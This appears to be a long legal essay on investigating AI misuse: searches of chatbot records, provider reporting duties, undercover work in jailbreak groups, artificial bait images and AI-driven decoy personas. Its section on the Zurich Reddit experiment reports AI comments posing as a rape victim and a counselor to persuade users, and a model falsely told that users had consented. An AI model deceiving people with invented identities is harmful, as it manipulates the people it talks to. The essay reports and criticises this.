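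Companies and universities must follow the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation. Even a public post under a pseudonym is personal data if someone can link it to an identifiable person. A security firm would usually rely on its "legitimate interests" as the legal basis for monitoring, and must weigh them against the rights of the people it watches. It must also tell them that it has their data, unless this would seriously undermine the work. Private firms generally need specific legal authority to process data about criminal offenses, so a list of suspected key thieves is riskier than an archive of posts. The regulation can also apply to an American firm that monitors the behavior of people in the EU.

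### Prompts in a provider's records

In 1970s cases about bank records and dialed telephone numbers, the US Supreme Court developed the third-party doctrine, which holds that people have no reasonable expectation of privacy in information they voluntarily give to a company. Applied strictly, that rule would leave every prompt unprotected, but the court has since limited it, as the Congressional Research Service's *Reverse Warrants and the Fourth Amendment* (2026) explains. In June 2026, in *Chatrie v. United States*, the court held that police had carried out a search when they obtained a man's location history from Google, even though he had opted in to the feature. Justice Kagan explained that users do not give up their privacy "just by doing the ordinary things cellphone users do", as quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

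The U.S. Supreme Court has not ruled on chatbot conversations. They are more like emails, whose contents a federal appeals court protected in 2010, than like dialed phone numbers, which are not protected. But in a Pennsylvania case about Google searches, the lead opinion found no expectation of privacy, because a user chooses to type the words and press Enter. A prosecutor could make the same argument about a prompt.

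Police might find a jailbreak on Telegram and ask a provider for every account that has pasted it. Requests like this are called reverse warrants because police start with evidence and work back to a suspect. Colorado's highest court found the scope of one such warrant reasonable. Police had asked who searched for the address of a house before a fatal arson there, and the request produced five IP addresses. The Fifth Circuit held that a warrant for phone location data was unconstitutional because Google had to search 592 million accounts to answer it.

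A long jailbreak is probably more distinctive than a street address, but searching for it would also identify security researchers and curious people who had committed no crime. The provider can run the same search on its own records without a judge's approval.

### Searches that companies make for themselves

The Fourth Amendment restrains the government, not private people. In *Burdeau v. McDowell* (1921), people acting for a company had broken into a dismissed manager's safes and desk and taken his papers, which later reached the Justice Department. The US Supreme Court let the department keep them because no official had taken part in the theft.

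Police may repeat a private search without a warrant but may not extend it. In *United States v. Brillhart*, Judge Newsom (2026) describes the two leading cases. In *Walter v. United States* (1980), a private party opened a misdirected package of films and read the explicit labels without watching the films. Government agents then watched them, which went beyond the private search and required a warrant. In *United States v. Jacobsen* (1984), workers at a freight company opened a damaged package, found bags of white powder inside a tube and called a drug agent. The agent was allowed to look again because it was virtually certain that he would learn nothing important beyond what the workers had told him.

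An AI company can easily make the mistake the agents made in *Walter*. If an employee reads two alarming messages and sends police the user's whole chat history, an officer who reads the rest may see messages that no private person has examined.

The same problem arose in *United States v. Ackerman* (2016), in an opinion by Neil Gorsuch, then an appeals judge. AOL's software had recognized one of four images attached to an email as CSAM. The company forwarded the email to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a nonprofit that receives such reports, and an analyst there opened the email and all four attachments. The court held that this went beyond AOL's search. It also held that NCMEC is part of the government, or at least its agent, because Congress has given it special duties and powers, including permission to receive images that nobody else may lawfully possess.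 Ackerman still lost his case, because the courts later decided that the analyst had acted in good faith.

### Files that only a computer has matched

AOL recognized the image by its hash, a short string of characters that software calculates from a file. Google uses a similar system. When an employee decides that an image is CSAM, Google stores its hash and compares it with the hashes of later uploads. If an upload matches, Google sometimes reports it without anyone opening it. Federal appeals courts disagree about whether a police officer may then open the file without a warrant.

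Thacker (2026), in *United States v. Lowers*, held for the Fourth Circuit that an officer needs a warrant to open files that a company's system has flagged but its staff have not opened. Someone had uploaded 156 files to Google Drive in September 2019, and Google's system matched all of them to known illegal images. Google's staff opened 31, and a detective later opened at least three of the others. The government argued that Google's privacy policy had warned users about scanning for illegal content. Thacker replied that the warning reduced the user's privacy without ending it. She also noted that the court had no evidence of how often Google's system made mistakes. Google said that the system finds "exact or very similar" images.

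The Second and Ninth Circuits agree that police need a warrant to look at the picture. In *United States v. Maher*, the Second Circuit reasoned that police learn more from looking at the picture than from its hash. Few defendants have benefited from these rulings. The Ninth Circuit overturned a conviction in 2021, but Lowers lost because police had found the evidence against him months later and after several independent steps. *What Google Finds the Government Sees* (Independent Women, 2026) notes that the Second Circuit admitted the evidence in *Maher* on good-faith grounds.

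The Fifth, Sixth and Eleventh Circuits allow officers to open the files. Newsom, who also wrote the Eleventh Circuit's ruling on the Playpen warrant, rejected the comparison with the film labels in *Walter* because a label is somebody's description of a film, whereas a computer produces a hash from the image data. If the hashes match, the officer is looking at a picture that a Google employee has already seen in another account. Newsom cited estimates that the chance of two different files sharing a hash is below one in a billion. His argument is convincing for exact copies, but a system that also matches similar images would need separate evidence of its accuracy.

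In January 2026, Wisconsin's Supreme Court ruled for the police in a case about a video that nobody at Snapchat had opened. Justice Crawford warned that the ruling "sanctions greater government intrusion in reliance on private companies' technological tools" (quoted in Wisconsin State Public Defender, *In eagerly awaited decision, SCOW holds that police did not exceed scope*, 2026). The defendant, Gasper, asked the US Supreme Court to hear the case, and the justices were due to consider his request on 28 September (U.S. Supreme Court docket, *Gasper v. Wisconsin*, 2026).

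Even the courts that favor the police might not let them read a conversation that only an AI provider's software has flagged. A hash match depends on a person having examined the same file before. Nobody has examined a new conversation or a newly generated image, and a classifier estimates whether it is dangerous. Newsom expressly left open whether a private search needs any human involvement. A provider that wants its reports to hold up in court should therefore have an employee read everything it sends.

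### When a company is working for the police

A private search becomes a government search if the company is acting as the government's agent. Courts commonly ask whether officials knew about and encouraged the search, and whether the company meant to help them or had reasons of its own. American law requires providers to report CSAM they find but does not require them to look for it. Courts have relied on that difference to treat scanning by companies such as AOL as private.

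An investigator at an AI company might join a jailbreak server on Discord, see a member selling stolen API keys, find his account with her employer and read his conversations. If she does this to protect the company's customers, it is a private search, and police may look at what she saw. It doesn't matter much that she also hopes he will go to prison. The searches behind Microsoft's planned criminal referrals over Storm-2139 would also be private, as long as officials had not directed them.

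If an FBI agent had given her the username and asked what the man was typing, a court would probably treat her search as the agent's, and the agent should have obtained a warrant. The company would have a better argument if it could show that it was already investigating him.

Standing arrangements between companies and police are harder to classify. A company is fairly safe if it uses a monthly meeting to hand over what it has already found, but not if police bring a list of usernames for it to look up, even if it is happy to help. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the US Supreme Court treated drug tests by private railroads as government searches even where federal rules only permitted them, partly because the government had encouraged the tests and wanted the results. A judge would want to know who proposed each search, who paid for it and whether the company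 would have done it anyway. Companies can make this easier to establish by recording their reasons before they contact the police. Anthropic writes that it shared intelligence from its 2026 investigations with authorities "where appropriate", but an outsider can't tell from this whether any authority had asked it to look.

In the United States, these distinctions matter much less for the Discord server itself. Police could have joined it under a false name without a warrant, so someone who reads it at their request is not helping them avoid one. European courts may look more closely at such help. In *M.M. v. the Netherlands* (2003), police suggested that a woman record her telephone calls with a lawyer and connected the recorder for her. The European Court of Human Rights held the state responsible and found a breach of Article 8 because the police had not followed the legal procedure for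 tapping a telephone.

### What US providers must report and what they must keep private

Even when a company acts on its own behalf, the law limits what it can tell the police. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 restricts what providers may disclose about their users, and a separate statute requires them to report certain crimes against children.

| What the provider has | What it may or must do |
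|---|---|
| Knowledge of apparent CSAM or, since 2024, of child sex trafficking or the online enticement of a child | Must report it to NCMEC and keep the reported material for a year |
| A good-faith belief that someone faces an emergency involving death or serious injury | May give the government the relevant messages and account details |
| Evidence of an attack on its own service, such as the use of stolen keys | May disclose what is necessary to protect its rights or property |
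| Account details without any messages | May share them with other companies, but may give them to the government only under an exception or legal process |
| Private messages that suggest some other past or future crime | Generally may not volunteer them, and police need a warrant or other legal process |

Under the Act, a provider may find it easier to give a suspected fraudster's account details to a rival AI company than to the police. Users can sue for damages if a company wrongly discloses their messages, but a judge cannot exclude the evidence solely because the disclosure broke the Act.

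It is also unclear whether the Act covers chatbots. Congress wrote it for services that carry messages between people or that store and process customers' data. A chatbot processes what its users type, but some of the Act's protection for processing services applies only if the company has no right to read the data for other purposes. AI companies often reserve that right for safety reviews or training. If the Act does not cover a chatbot, its provider is much freer to volunteer conversations to police, limited mainly by its privacy policy and state law.

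### A diary, a stalker and a school shooting

In late September 2026, deputies in Lee County, Florida, arrested a 30-year-old woman after Anthropic reported her conversation with Claude. Early on 26 September, she allegedly wrote that she was about to "shoot up" the sheriff's office, and about twenty hours later that she had got a new gun (Dellinger, 2026, *Florida Woman Arrested Following Conversation With Claude That Allegedly Included ‘Threats’*). According to Constantin (2026), in *‘You are never truly anonymous’*, automated monitoring flagged the statements and a human review team reported them. The woman later said she uses AI like a "diary". Prosecutors charged her with making a written threat, which carries up to 15 years in prison.

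A threat against a specific place, followed by news of a gun, plausibly meets the emergency exception. Whether she committed the crime is less clear. The Florida statute applies to threats sent in a way that another person may see, and she was writing to a machine. If the people who could see her messages were Anthropic's reviewers, the company's monitoring may have supplied that element of the offense. Her defense could also argue that she thought her messages were as private as a diary, and so wasn't threatening anybody.

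Anthropic's policies also use different standards. A support page quoted by Dellinger allows disclosure in an emergency that may lead to "imminent physical harm or death". The privacy policy quoted by Constantin also covers serious harm to property and doesn't mention an emergency. A company cannot widen a federal exception by rewriting its policy, although it might argue that its users had consented.

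An earlier case from Florida shows more clearly what a report can add. A 25-year-old financial analyst told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month, and described waiting for her outside her gym with flowers and a gun. OpenAI's software flagged the conversations, and its staff reviewed them and reported them to the FBI, which passed them to the local sheriff about six days before his arrest in May 2026. Detectives compared the logs with his text messages to the woman and found the same pattern. According to *第一个被AI 报警抓进去的人* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site 虎嗅网, he pleaded guilty and received eight years' probation. He had told ChatGPT that she did not know about the threats, so without the report she might not have learned of them in time.

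OpenAI faces the opposite complaint over the February 2026 school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The province sued the company in California in September. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026) reports the allegations that OpenAI had flagged the attacker's conversations but did not warn the police, and that it never delivered the safety reforms it promised after the shooting. OpenAI said after the shooting that it had banned the account months earlier, but that the conversations had not shown the credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm it required for a referral.

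The province also objects to OpenAI's conduct after the attack. Its attorney general, Niki Sharma, said the company had refused to share the attacker's chat history with the government (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). US law treats the two complaints differently. Before the attack, the emergency exception would have given OpenAI considerable room to warn the police if it honestly believed someone was in danger. After the attack, the emergency was over, and a government that wants messages for an inquiry or a lawsuit usually has to use legal process. OpenAI may therefore have a better defense for withholding the records than for not warning the police before the shooting.

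### Whether providers should report more

Tumbler Ridge has strengthened the case for wider reporting. A provider may be the only outsider who knows about a plan, and people can die if it wrongly decides to stay silent. Some people compare chatbots with therapists, who in California have had a duty since the *Tarasoff* ruling of 1976 to take reasonable steps to protect someone whom a patient seriously threatens. But a therapist knows the patient and can ask questions, while a reviewer at an AI company sees a transcript, perhaps from a novelist or from someone who is furious and will calm down by the evening.

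Human review does not prevent every false report. In 2022, Kashmir Hill described in the *New York Times* how Google had reported a San Francisco father who photographed his small son's swollen groin for a doctor. Police investigated and found no crime, but Google still refused to restore his account. A new law that punished companies for missing a threat but not for reporting an innocent person would give them a strong incentive to report anything doubtful.

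Police also have to be able to act on what they receive. In the Lowers case, Google sent its report within three days. NCMEC took about five weeks to forward it and sent it to the wrong county, where the sheriff's office left it for almost half a year. Investigators first interviewed Lowers 14 months after the upload. Reports of an imminent shooting presumably move faster, as they did in both Florida cases, but too many weak reports would slow down the urgent ones too.

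Wider reporting could also discourage people from describing violent thoughts to a chatbot. Some would lose a harmless outlet, and others would lose a chance to be told to get help. According to 虎嗅网, OpenAI reports threats against other people but not conversations about self-harm, which reduces this problem for suicidal users. The sheriff's warning to users that "you are never truly anonymous" seems likely to make people more guarded, though none of the three cases shows how many have become so.

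A law requiring providers to search every conversation for threats could weaken prosecutions, because courts might treat the searches as the government's own and exclude the evidence for lack of a warrant. A duty to report only what a company already knows avoids most of that risk, but it gives companies a reason not to look. The European Union's Digital Services Act takes roughly this approach. A hosting service that becomes aware of a suspected crime threatening someone's life or safety must promptly tell the authorities, but governments may not impose a general duty to monitor users. It is unsettled whether an ordinary chatbot counts as a hosting service.

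A similar duty in the United States would be reasonable if it applied only after an employee had read the messages and found a specific, credible threat to someone's life. It would have covered the analyst's plan outside the gym and probably the messages about the sheriff's office. Whether it would have covered Tumbler Ridge depends on what the attacker wrote, which OpenAI has not shown to the province.

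## Bait, purchases and AI-generated identities

A provider can legally read its own records, but an investigator inside a misuse community may have to do things that are normally crimes. Sellers want money, closed groups want proof that a newcomer is one of them, and some of the evidence is illegal for most people to possess. What investigators may legally do depends mainly on whether they work for the police and in which country.

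| Act | Private investigator under US federal law | Police |
|---|---|---|
| Paying a seller | Low risk when buying back one's own or a client's data, unless the seller is under sanctions | Usually lawful with approval |
| Using a stolen API key | Needs permission from the key's owner and the provider | Needs the same permission or legal authority such as a warrant |
| Breaking into a forum's server | A crime | Lawful with a warrant in many countries |
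| Holding or sharing CSAM | A crime, with very narrow exceptions | May hold it as evidence; rules on sharing differ, and Germany allows only artificial images |
| Supplying a jailbreak to gain trust | Dangerous if a member plans to commit a crime with it | Possible with authorization in the UK and Australia |

### What private investigators may do and buy

The 2020 guidance from the US Department of Justice is the most detailed official advice for private investigators. It covers only federal criminal law and has no legal force. The department wrote it before stolen access to AI models was widely traded, but its advice about stolen passwords and card numbers applies fairly well to API keys.

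An investigator may use an invented identity but should not claim any special status under it. Impersonating a federal officer is a crime, so an analyst who poses as a corrupt FBI agent to impress forum members could be prosecuted.

The safest way to enter a forum is with a login that its operators provided. Exploiting a flaw in the forum's software can violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and secretly intercepting members' messages on the server can violate federal wiretap law, even if every member is a criminal. The US Department of Justice also warns that ignoring a forum's own access rules may raise legal questions, which could give legal weight to a criminal's "no researchers" notice. Such a notice has seemed less likely to carry legal weight since 2021, when the US Supreme Court narrowed the Act in *Van Buren v. United States*.

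Gaining members' trust is riskier. An otherwise lawful act can count as aiding a crime if someone does it to help the crime succeed. The department therefore advises investigators to give members nothing "true, accurate, or useful" that could advance a crime.

This advice is hard to follow in a jailbreak group, because members can test a prompt within a minute and one that fails exposes the investigator. Sharing a working prompt may be legal if the members want erotic fiction, but it could make the investigator an accomplice if he knows that one of them wants it for ransomware. A provider could give its own investigator a jailbreak that it plans to block within days, though members could use it until then.

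Federal prosecutors have not typically charged people who merely try to buy back their own stolen data. A security firm may do the same for a client who authorizes it. But a broker's batch of API keys often comes from many victims. A buyer who finds other people's data in a purchase should set it aside, stop looking at it and promptly contact the police or the owners. A firm should never require the owners to buy its services before it returns their data, because that could look like extortion.

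Knowingly buying a stolen trade secret can be a crime if the buyer means to benefit anyone except its owner and knows that this will injure the owner. An investigator who hears that someone is selling a company's stolen model weights (the files that contain a trained model) should get that company's permission before paying. Some malware is illegal even to possess because its main use is to secretly intercept other people's communications. The department suggests talking to the police before buying it.

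Buying from an anonymous seller can also violate US sanctions, which forbid dealings with certain people and organizations, including some in Iran, North Korea and Russia. A buyer who didn't know who was behind an alias is unlikely to face criminal charges, which require willful conduct, but the Treasury can still impose a civil penalty. Microsoft believes one of the developers behind Storm-2139 lives in Iran, so an American who bought access from that network might have taken this risk without knowing it.

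By these standards, paying $40 for the video account that a seller offered Okta would probably have carried little criminal risk if the video company had agreed and the seller was not under sanctions. With a stolen key, the greater risk comes after the purchase, because testing whether the key works means using a stranger's account. A security firm that has bought one should send it to the provider, which can look it up in its own records without using it.

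Even a lawful purchase may achieve little. The seller can keep the money and deliver nothing, sell copies to others, or hide malware in the files. The payment may also finance the next theft.

### How far police may break the law

American federal agents rely mostly on internal guidelines and on exceptions in particular statutes. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, for example, does not apply to lawfully authorized police investigations. Britain and Australia have general laws on crimes committed during undercover work, while Germany has a narrow exception for one kind of evidence.

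Britain's Covert Human Intelligence Sources (Criminal Conduct) Act 2021 lets the police, the intelligence services and some other public bodies authorize a source to commit crimes. The source can be an officer or a civilian, so the Act could cover a hobbyist who helps the police from inside a jailbreak group. The approving official must believe that the crime is proportionate, and necessary for national security, for preventing or detecting crime or disorder, or for the country's economic well-being. Barristers at Mountford Chambers point out that the Act omits "reasonably" before "believes".

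The Act itself puts no crime off limits, although ministers can prohibit particular kinds of conduct by order. In the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Second Special Report of Session 2019–21* (2021), British lawmakers recommended a ban on authorizing serious offenses, similar to one in Canada's law on its intelligence service. The offenses in the Canadian ban include killing people and violating their sexual integrity. The British government refused, mainly because it feared that gangs would use a list of banned offenses to test suspected informants.

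That fear is reasonable, since abuse forums already test newcomers by demanding illegal images. But the forums began doing so without an official list, and a gang that suspects an informant can likewise guess that the police will not let him kill someone.

Australia publishes its limits in Part IAB of the federal Crimes Act 1914. A senior official can approve a "controlled operation", in which police may commit specified offenses while investigating a serious crime. Civilians may take part only where an officer could not adequately do the job. The operation must not seriously endanger anyone's health or safety, involve a sexual offense, or cause significant loss of property. It must not be likely to induce someone to commit a crime they would not otherwise have intended. An Australian officer could therefore probably get permission to buy stolen API keys or supply a jailbreak, but not to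 pressure a reluctant hobbyist into writing malware.

Parliament wrote these rules with drugs and guns in mind, and required police to control any illegal goods when the operation ended. Officers can do this with a package of heroin, but they cannot recover a picture once others have copied it. In 2021, Parliament relaxed the requirement for online operations. This made the law workable on the internet, but removed a safeguard where illegal material is easiest to copy. The Queensland officers who posted abuse images on Childs Play worked under a separate state law.

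### Germany's artificial images

Undercover officers in Germany generally may not commit crimes, which kept them out of many abuse forums. According to a 2020 report by the legal affairs committee of the Bundestag, Germany's federal parliament (*Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Recht und Verbraucherschutz*), most closed forums require users to supply illegal images when they register, and again at intervals to stay. German officials call this the *Keuschheitsprobe*, or chastity test.

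A law of March 2020 lets police pass the test with artificial images. The images must not show real events, and officers may not make them from a photograph or video of a child or teenager. This rules out collages and altered photographs but allows drawings and AI-generated images. Officers may use artificial images only in a criminal investigation that would otherwise be hopeless or much harder.

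A court must also approve the operation, in writing and for a limited time, after the police show that they have thoroughly prepared the officers involved. In an emergency a prosecutor can approve it, but the police must stop if the court does not agree within three working days.

The committee supported this exception unanimously, though some parties had reservations. The Greens repeated the principle that the state should not commit crimes to solve others, but did not want to block a method that experts expected to help. The Left Party called access to the forums important and wondered whether offenders who had heard about the law would now be more cautious.

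Nobody seems to know how well the method works. In *Künstliche Kinderpornographie und Einsatz von Kinderpornographie als Druckmittel* (2020), Löw and Graupner, two opposition members of the Bavarian parliament, asked their state government how many suspects it had found this way. The government replied that its police had used artificial images since the law took effect but that it kept no statistics on the results. A state that permits such an unusual method should at least count how often officers use it and how many offenders or children they identify.

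In 2021, Germany extended the exception to written instructions for abusing children, but the drafters made mistakes in the rule on court approval. It cited the wrong section of the criminal code and left out one of the acts for which lawmakers had meant to require a judge's consent. The Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung der Strafprozessordnung* (2021), a bill from the Christian Democrats, proposed to correct both mistakes. Pending a correction, courts had to interpret the rule according to what parliament had evidently meant.

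### Does artificial bait harm a child?

Supporters argue that an artificial picture lets police enter a forum without circulating a record of anyone's abuse. The mother whose daughter appeared on Childs Play had reason to object to the police running that site, but an artificial picture shows no real child whose mother could object. Getting into the forum may also protect real children. The British government warns in its factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* that restricted groups often demand newly made abuse images as a condition of entry, and that some people may abuse children specifically to meet that demand.

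Artificial bait may still involve real children, depending partly on how the police make it. The German committee noted that the law does not exclude training the image generator on real abuse pictures, because training comes before the "production" that the law regulates and the training pictures are not part of the result. This may be a correct reading of the statute, but the victims in those pictures might not accept the distinction. Even an ordinary generator may have been trained on such images. Steinebach, Drechsler and Schröder, in *KI-generierte Abbildungen von Kindesmissbrauch*, cite research that found real abuse images in large training datasets. Police could answer this objection by using only a model whose training data they have checked, though that would be difficult with most existing models.

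Another objection is that the picture can keep circulating after the operation ends. Forum members can copy it, alter it, or use it to persuade a child that such pictures are normal. Riehle (2025) argues in *Hit against AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* that fully artificial images still sexualize children as a group.

Artificial images can also waste the time of people looking for real victims. If investigators in another country cannot tell that a picture is artificial, they have to search for a child who does not exist. German police could reduce this problem by giving other forces the hash of every picture they post, but a hash that matches only exact copies would miss altered versions.

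Artificial bait may also stop working. The IWF (2026), a British charity that finds and removes abuse images online, found more AI-generated ones in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. When anyone can produce such an image in seconds, sharing one proves little about a newcomer. Forums might then demand something harder to fake, such as new footage of a real child. Artificial bait, and the spread of artificial images generally, could therefore make the entry test more dangerous for children.

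Artificial bait is clearly better than the real images that Argos posted. It is harder to say whether artificial bait is better than no bait without knowing how many children it has helped police find.

Police can sometimes find buyers without using images. In March 2026, an international operation led by Germany shut down more than 373,000 dark-web addresses that one person had run. *Operation Alice Exposes Fraudulent CSAM Platform* (Riehle, 2026) reports that more than 90,000 of them advertised abuse material. According to heise online's *Operation Alice* (2026), these were fake shops that took customers' money and delivered nothing. Although a swindler rather than the police built them, the investigation led to hundreds of customers. A police-run shop could presumably do the same, as the British agency's fake attack-for-hire sites did, but it would not get officers into a forum where members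 trade with each other.

### British law on abuse-image generators

Making, possessing or sharing AI-generated CSAM is already a crime in the UK, but when the government published its factsheet in May 2026, it was not a crime to possess a model adapted to produce it. Offenders train ordinary models on abuse images or on pictures of a particular child, and sell the resulting models. The IWF found one web page with links to models that imitate 128 named victims.

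Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offense to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply a tool designed for making child sexual abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. The tool can be a program, a file or an online service. General-purpose models fall outside the offense unless someone has adapted them for this purpose. The Act became law on 29 April 2026, but this section was still not in force in July.

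The Act gives a defense to anyone who can prove they acted to prevent, detect or investigate crime. A private researcher could try to use this defense, but would have to prove their purpose in court after being charged. The intelligence services and Ofcom, the online safety regulator, also have defenses.

The defense covers the tool but not the images it makes. A British police force that seized an uncensored image generator could rely on the defense to keep the model, but would need separate legal grounds to let it produce new abuse images for customers.

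Companies testing their own models face a similar problem, because asking an image model for CSAM to see whether it refuses may create an illegal image. The Act lets a government minister permit selected organizations to possess these tools for purposes such as testing what a model can do, so a company cannot decide for itself that its testing is legitimate.

The Act also makes it an offense to run or maintain an online service with the intention of facilitating child sexual abuse. An undercover officer who became a group's administrator, as the Italian officer did, might write its code or control its membership without that intention. But the more he helps the group, the more carefully his force will need to record his reasons.

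### Faces that belong to nobody

Police also use artificial images to invent potential victims. *Cops Used AI Generated Photos of a Child* (Cole, 2026) traces the practice to Sweetie, an animated girl that the Dutch children's charity Terre des Hommes created in 2013. Sweetie appeared on video chats as a ten-year-old from the Philippines, and the charity's staff wrote her messages. Terre des Hommes reported that about 20,000 men approached her in ten weeks. It identified 1,000 who had offered money to watch her perform sexual acts and gave their details to the police.

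An Australian court convicted the first of them in 2014, but the publicly known convictions are a small fraction of the 1,000. Europol responded cautiously at the time, saying intrusive investigations should be left to the police. In some countries, the law was also an obstacle because the crime required a real child, which protected people who wrote to a bot. A German cybercrime prosecutor told the Bundestag in 2019 that offenders regularly escaped punishment just because the supposed child was an undercover officer or another adult.

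A 2020 German law closed a legal gap by making it a crime to groom someone whom the offender wrongly believes to be a child. Without this change, an artificial child would have been much less useful to German prosecutors. The Greens, the Left Party and the liberal FDP opposed this part of the law. The FDP argued that a message to a police officer harms no child, and the Left Party thought the change came close to punishing people for their attitudes. Supporters replied that such a message did not always give police enough grounds to investigate the sender for other crimes.

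The technology has since become cheap enough for a local police force to use. In a case Cole reported in October 2026, an officer in Livonia, Michigan, put an AI-generated picture of a teenage boy on a dating app under the name "Caleb" and gave no age. A man wrote to the account, moved the conversation to WhatsApp and asked how old Caleb was. The officer answered that Caleb was 15, and the man allegedly continued with sexual messages and drove from the Chicago area to meet him.

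Police arrested him when he got out of his car. According to the officer's affidavit, he later admitted everything and told her he worked at a high school. A court has yet to decide the case.

The officer wrote Caleb's messages herself, so AI played a smaller part in the conversation than the headline suggests. She identified the suspect from his phone number and pictures of his face, using a commercial database and face recognition. Police then used license plate readers to track his car to the meeting. With a generated picture, police did not have to use a photograph of a real teenager, whom a suspect might later find. It also gave the officer more control over how old Caleb looked. A face that could pass for 20 might give a suspect an excuse, so police should keep the picture and the prompt used to generate it for the defense to examine.

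Cole describes similar cases. In Connecticut, an officer used software to look like a 14-year-old girl on video, and police charged a 24-year-old man. Investigators also used generated pictures of children to catch a man distributing CSAM, and a federal court recently sentenced him to 12 years. New Mexico investigators used the method to test a company instead of a suspect. They set up a Snapchat account with generated images of a child, and the state alleges in a lawsuit that Snapchat recommended it to other accounts whose names openly referred to child abuse.

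### Massive Blue's automated personas

Massive Blue, an American company, sells police a product called Overwatch, which uses software to hold conversations as invented characters. 404 Media and *Wired* reported on it in April 2025, using contracts and sales documents. The characters included a 14-year-old boy and a lonely, divorced woman interested in activism. They could talk to suspected traffickers and to "college protesters". Cole writes that police departments near the US border use such characters to monitor protesters and activists.

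There was little evidence that the product worked. Pinal County, Arizona, had agreed to pay $360,000 for it, but the reporters knew of no arrests it had led to. Yuma County, also in Arizona, had tried it for $10,000 and did not renew, saying it did not meet the county's needs. The lack of known arrests does not prove that the product failed, since investigations can take years and police may not reveal how they found a suspect. But the Michigan officer made an arrest within weeks using one picture and messages she typed herself, so Massive Blue ought to show what its automation adds.

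### One operator and thousands of conversations

A police officer can hold only a few undercover conversations at a time, so the department has to choose its suspects with some care. Software removes that limit. At almost no extra cost, a department could have software pose as a friendly stranger and message every member of a jailbreak server, including hundreds of hobbyists whom no officer would have spent time investigating.

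Supervision does not become cheaper at the same rate. If a department runs 5,000 conversations and the software sends 40 messages a day in each, reading one day's output at ten seconds per message would take about 556 hours, or around 70 people working full time. In practice, the department would read only the conversations that another program had flagged. If the software did something improper in one message out of a thousand, such as pressing a reluctant person to commit a crime, it would do so 200 times a day.

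A careful department could also use the software to make undercover work fairer. It could standardize the opening message, forbid certain kinds of persuasion and keep a complete record, whereas a tired officer may improvise. It could also count how many people declined, which York Region's officers never did. But these benefits depend on someone setting and checking the limits. A company selling automated characters has a reason to advertise how many suspects the characters find rather than how many innocent people they bother.

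Existing laws assume that an officer maintains the relationship. Britain defines a covert human intelligence source as a person, and Germany requires a court to be told that the officers using artificial images are well prepared. If software holds the conversation, the officer who starts it would presumably need authorization. It is unclear whether one approval could cover thousands of relationships with people the officer has never considered individually.

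Invented members can also distort what investigators learn. In a small Telegram group, several police forces, security firms and researchers might each run a few characters without telling one another. One character might ask for a jailbreak, another might offer it, and a third might report that demand is growing. Investigators have met each other undercover before, but software could make this common enough to make estimates of the amount of misuse unreliable.

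People who have done nothing wrong would also have reason to trust strangers less. An activist who knows that police use AI-generated protesters may stop discussing plans online with anyone new, and someone seeking help with a drug problem may wonder whether a sympathetic stranger in a chat is a program run by police.

### The University of Zurich's secret experiment

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich used AI-generated identities to deceive members of r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions. They posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments, although the forum's rules forbade undisclosed AI comments. The moderators learned about the experiment only after it ended, and told the members in April 2025.

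In different comments, the AI claimed to be a rape victim, a trauma counselor and a Black man who opposed the Black Lives Matter movement. For some replies, a second model estimated the other person's age, sex, ethnicity, location and politics from earlier posts so that the first could adapt its argument. The researchers falsely told the model that the users had given informed consent. People who misuse AI make similar false claims, such as telling a model that they are authorized to attack a website.

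Members of the forum award a "delta" to comments that change their minds. In a draft paper, the researchers reported that the AI's comments earned one between 9 and 18 percent of the time, depending on the method, compared with about 3 percent for human commenters. But the AI could invent a personal history to suit each argument, such as having worked as a trauma counselor, and honest members could not. The comparison therefore does not separate the effect of arguing well from the effect of lying.

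The researchers said that they had checked every comment before posting it, that asking for consent would have ruined the experiment, and that the public needed to know how persuasive such systems could be. The university's ethics committee had raised concerns beforehand but had no power to stop the study. After the protests, the researchers decided not to publish their results.

Undercover police also argue that asking permission would defeat the purpose, but they can usually point to a suspected crime. The people on r/changemyview had only offered to discuss their opinions. Many members of jailbreak groups are in a similar position, since they may have broken a company's rules without committing a crime. If a research team sent automated characters to befriend a thousand of them, it might deceive hundreds of hobbyists for every criminal it found. The team could learn some of the same things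 by reading public posts or asking for interviews under its own name, as social scientists have long done with hackers.

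## Who approves covert work and who checks it

Police are allowed to do more under a false identity than anyone else, and they also need the most permission. A university researcher who wants to join a private jailbreak group usually needs an ethics board's approval, while an AI company's investigator may need only a manager's.

| Who is watching | Who approves | Time limit | Who checks from outside |
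|---|---|---|---|
| FBI | The head of a field office, or headquarters for sensitive operations | Six months, renewable | Justice Department lawyers beforehand in sensitive cases, and the department's inspector general afterwards |
| UK police | A senior officer, joined by a judge if an undercover officer stays more than a year | Twelve months, renewable | Independent inspectors and a tribunal |
| University researchers | An ethics board | Whatever the approved plan sets | Rarely anyone while the research is going on |
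| AI providers and security firms | Whoever the company chooses | None in law | Data protection regulators in some countries, usually after a complaint |

### The FBI's review committee

In *The Attorney General's Guidelines on Federal Bureau of Investigation Undercover Operations*, the US Department of Justice defines an undercover operation as a series of contacts with the person under investigation, generally more than three. Only contacts that yield useful information count, and a series of online messages may count as one contact. An agent could therefore exchange many messages with a jailbreak seller before the full approval process applied.

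The head of a field office can approve an ordinary operation in writing. He or she must weigh the likely evidence against the risks of injury, financial loss, invasion of privacy and crimes by the undercover employee, and find that the operation will intrude as little as possible. The approval lasts six months, and the office can renew it once.

An FBI undercover proposal goes to headquarters and then to the Criminal Undercover Operations Review Committee if it involves any of fifteen "sensitive circumstances." These include investigating a political organization, running a business as a front, and supplying something essential to a crime that the suspect could not reasonably get elsewhere. The committee consists of FBI staff and lawyers from the Justice Department's Criminal Division. It would probably have to review an FBI plan to sell a chatbot under an invented brand, or to give a malware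 group a jailbreak that nobody else had.

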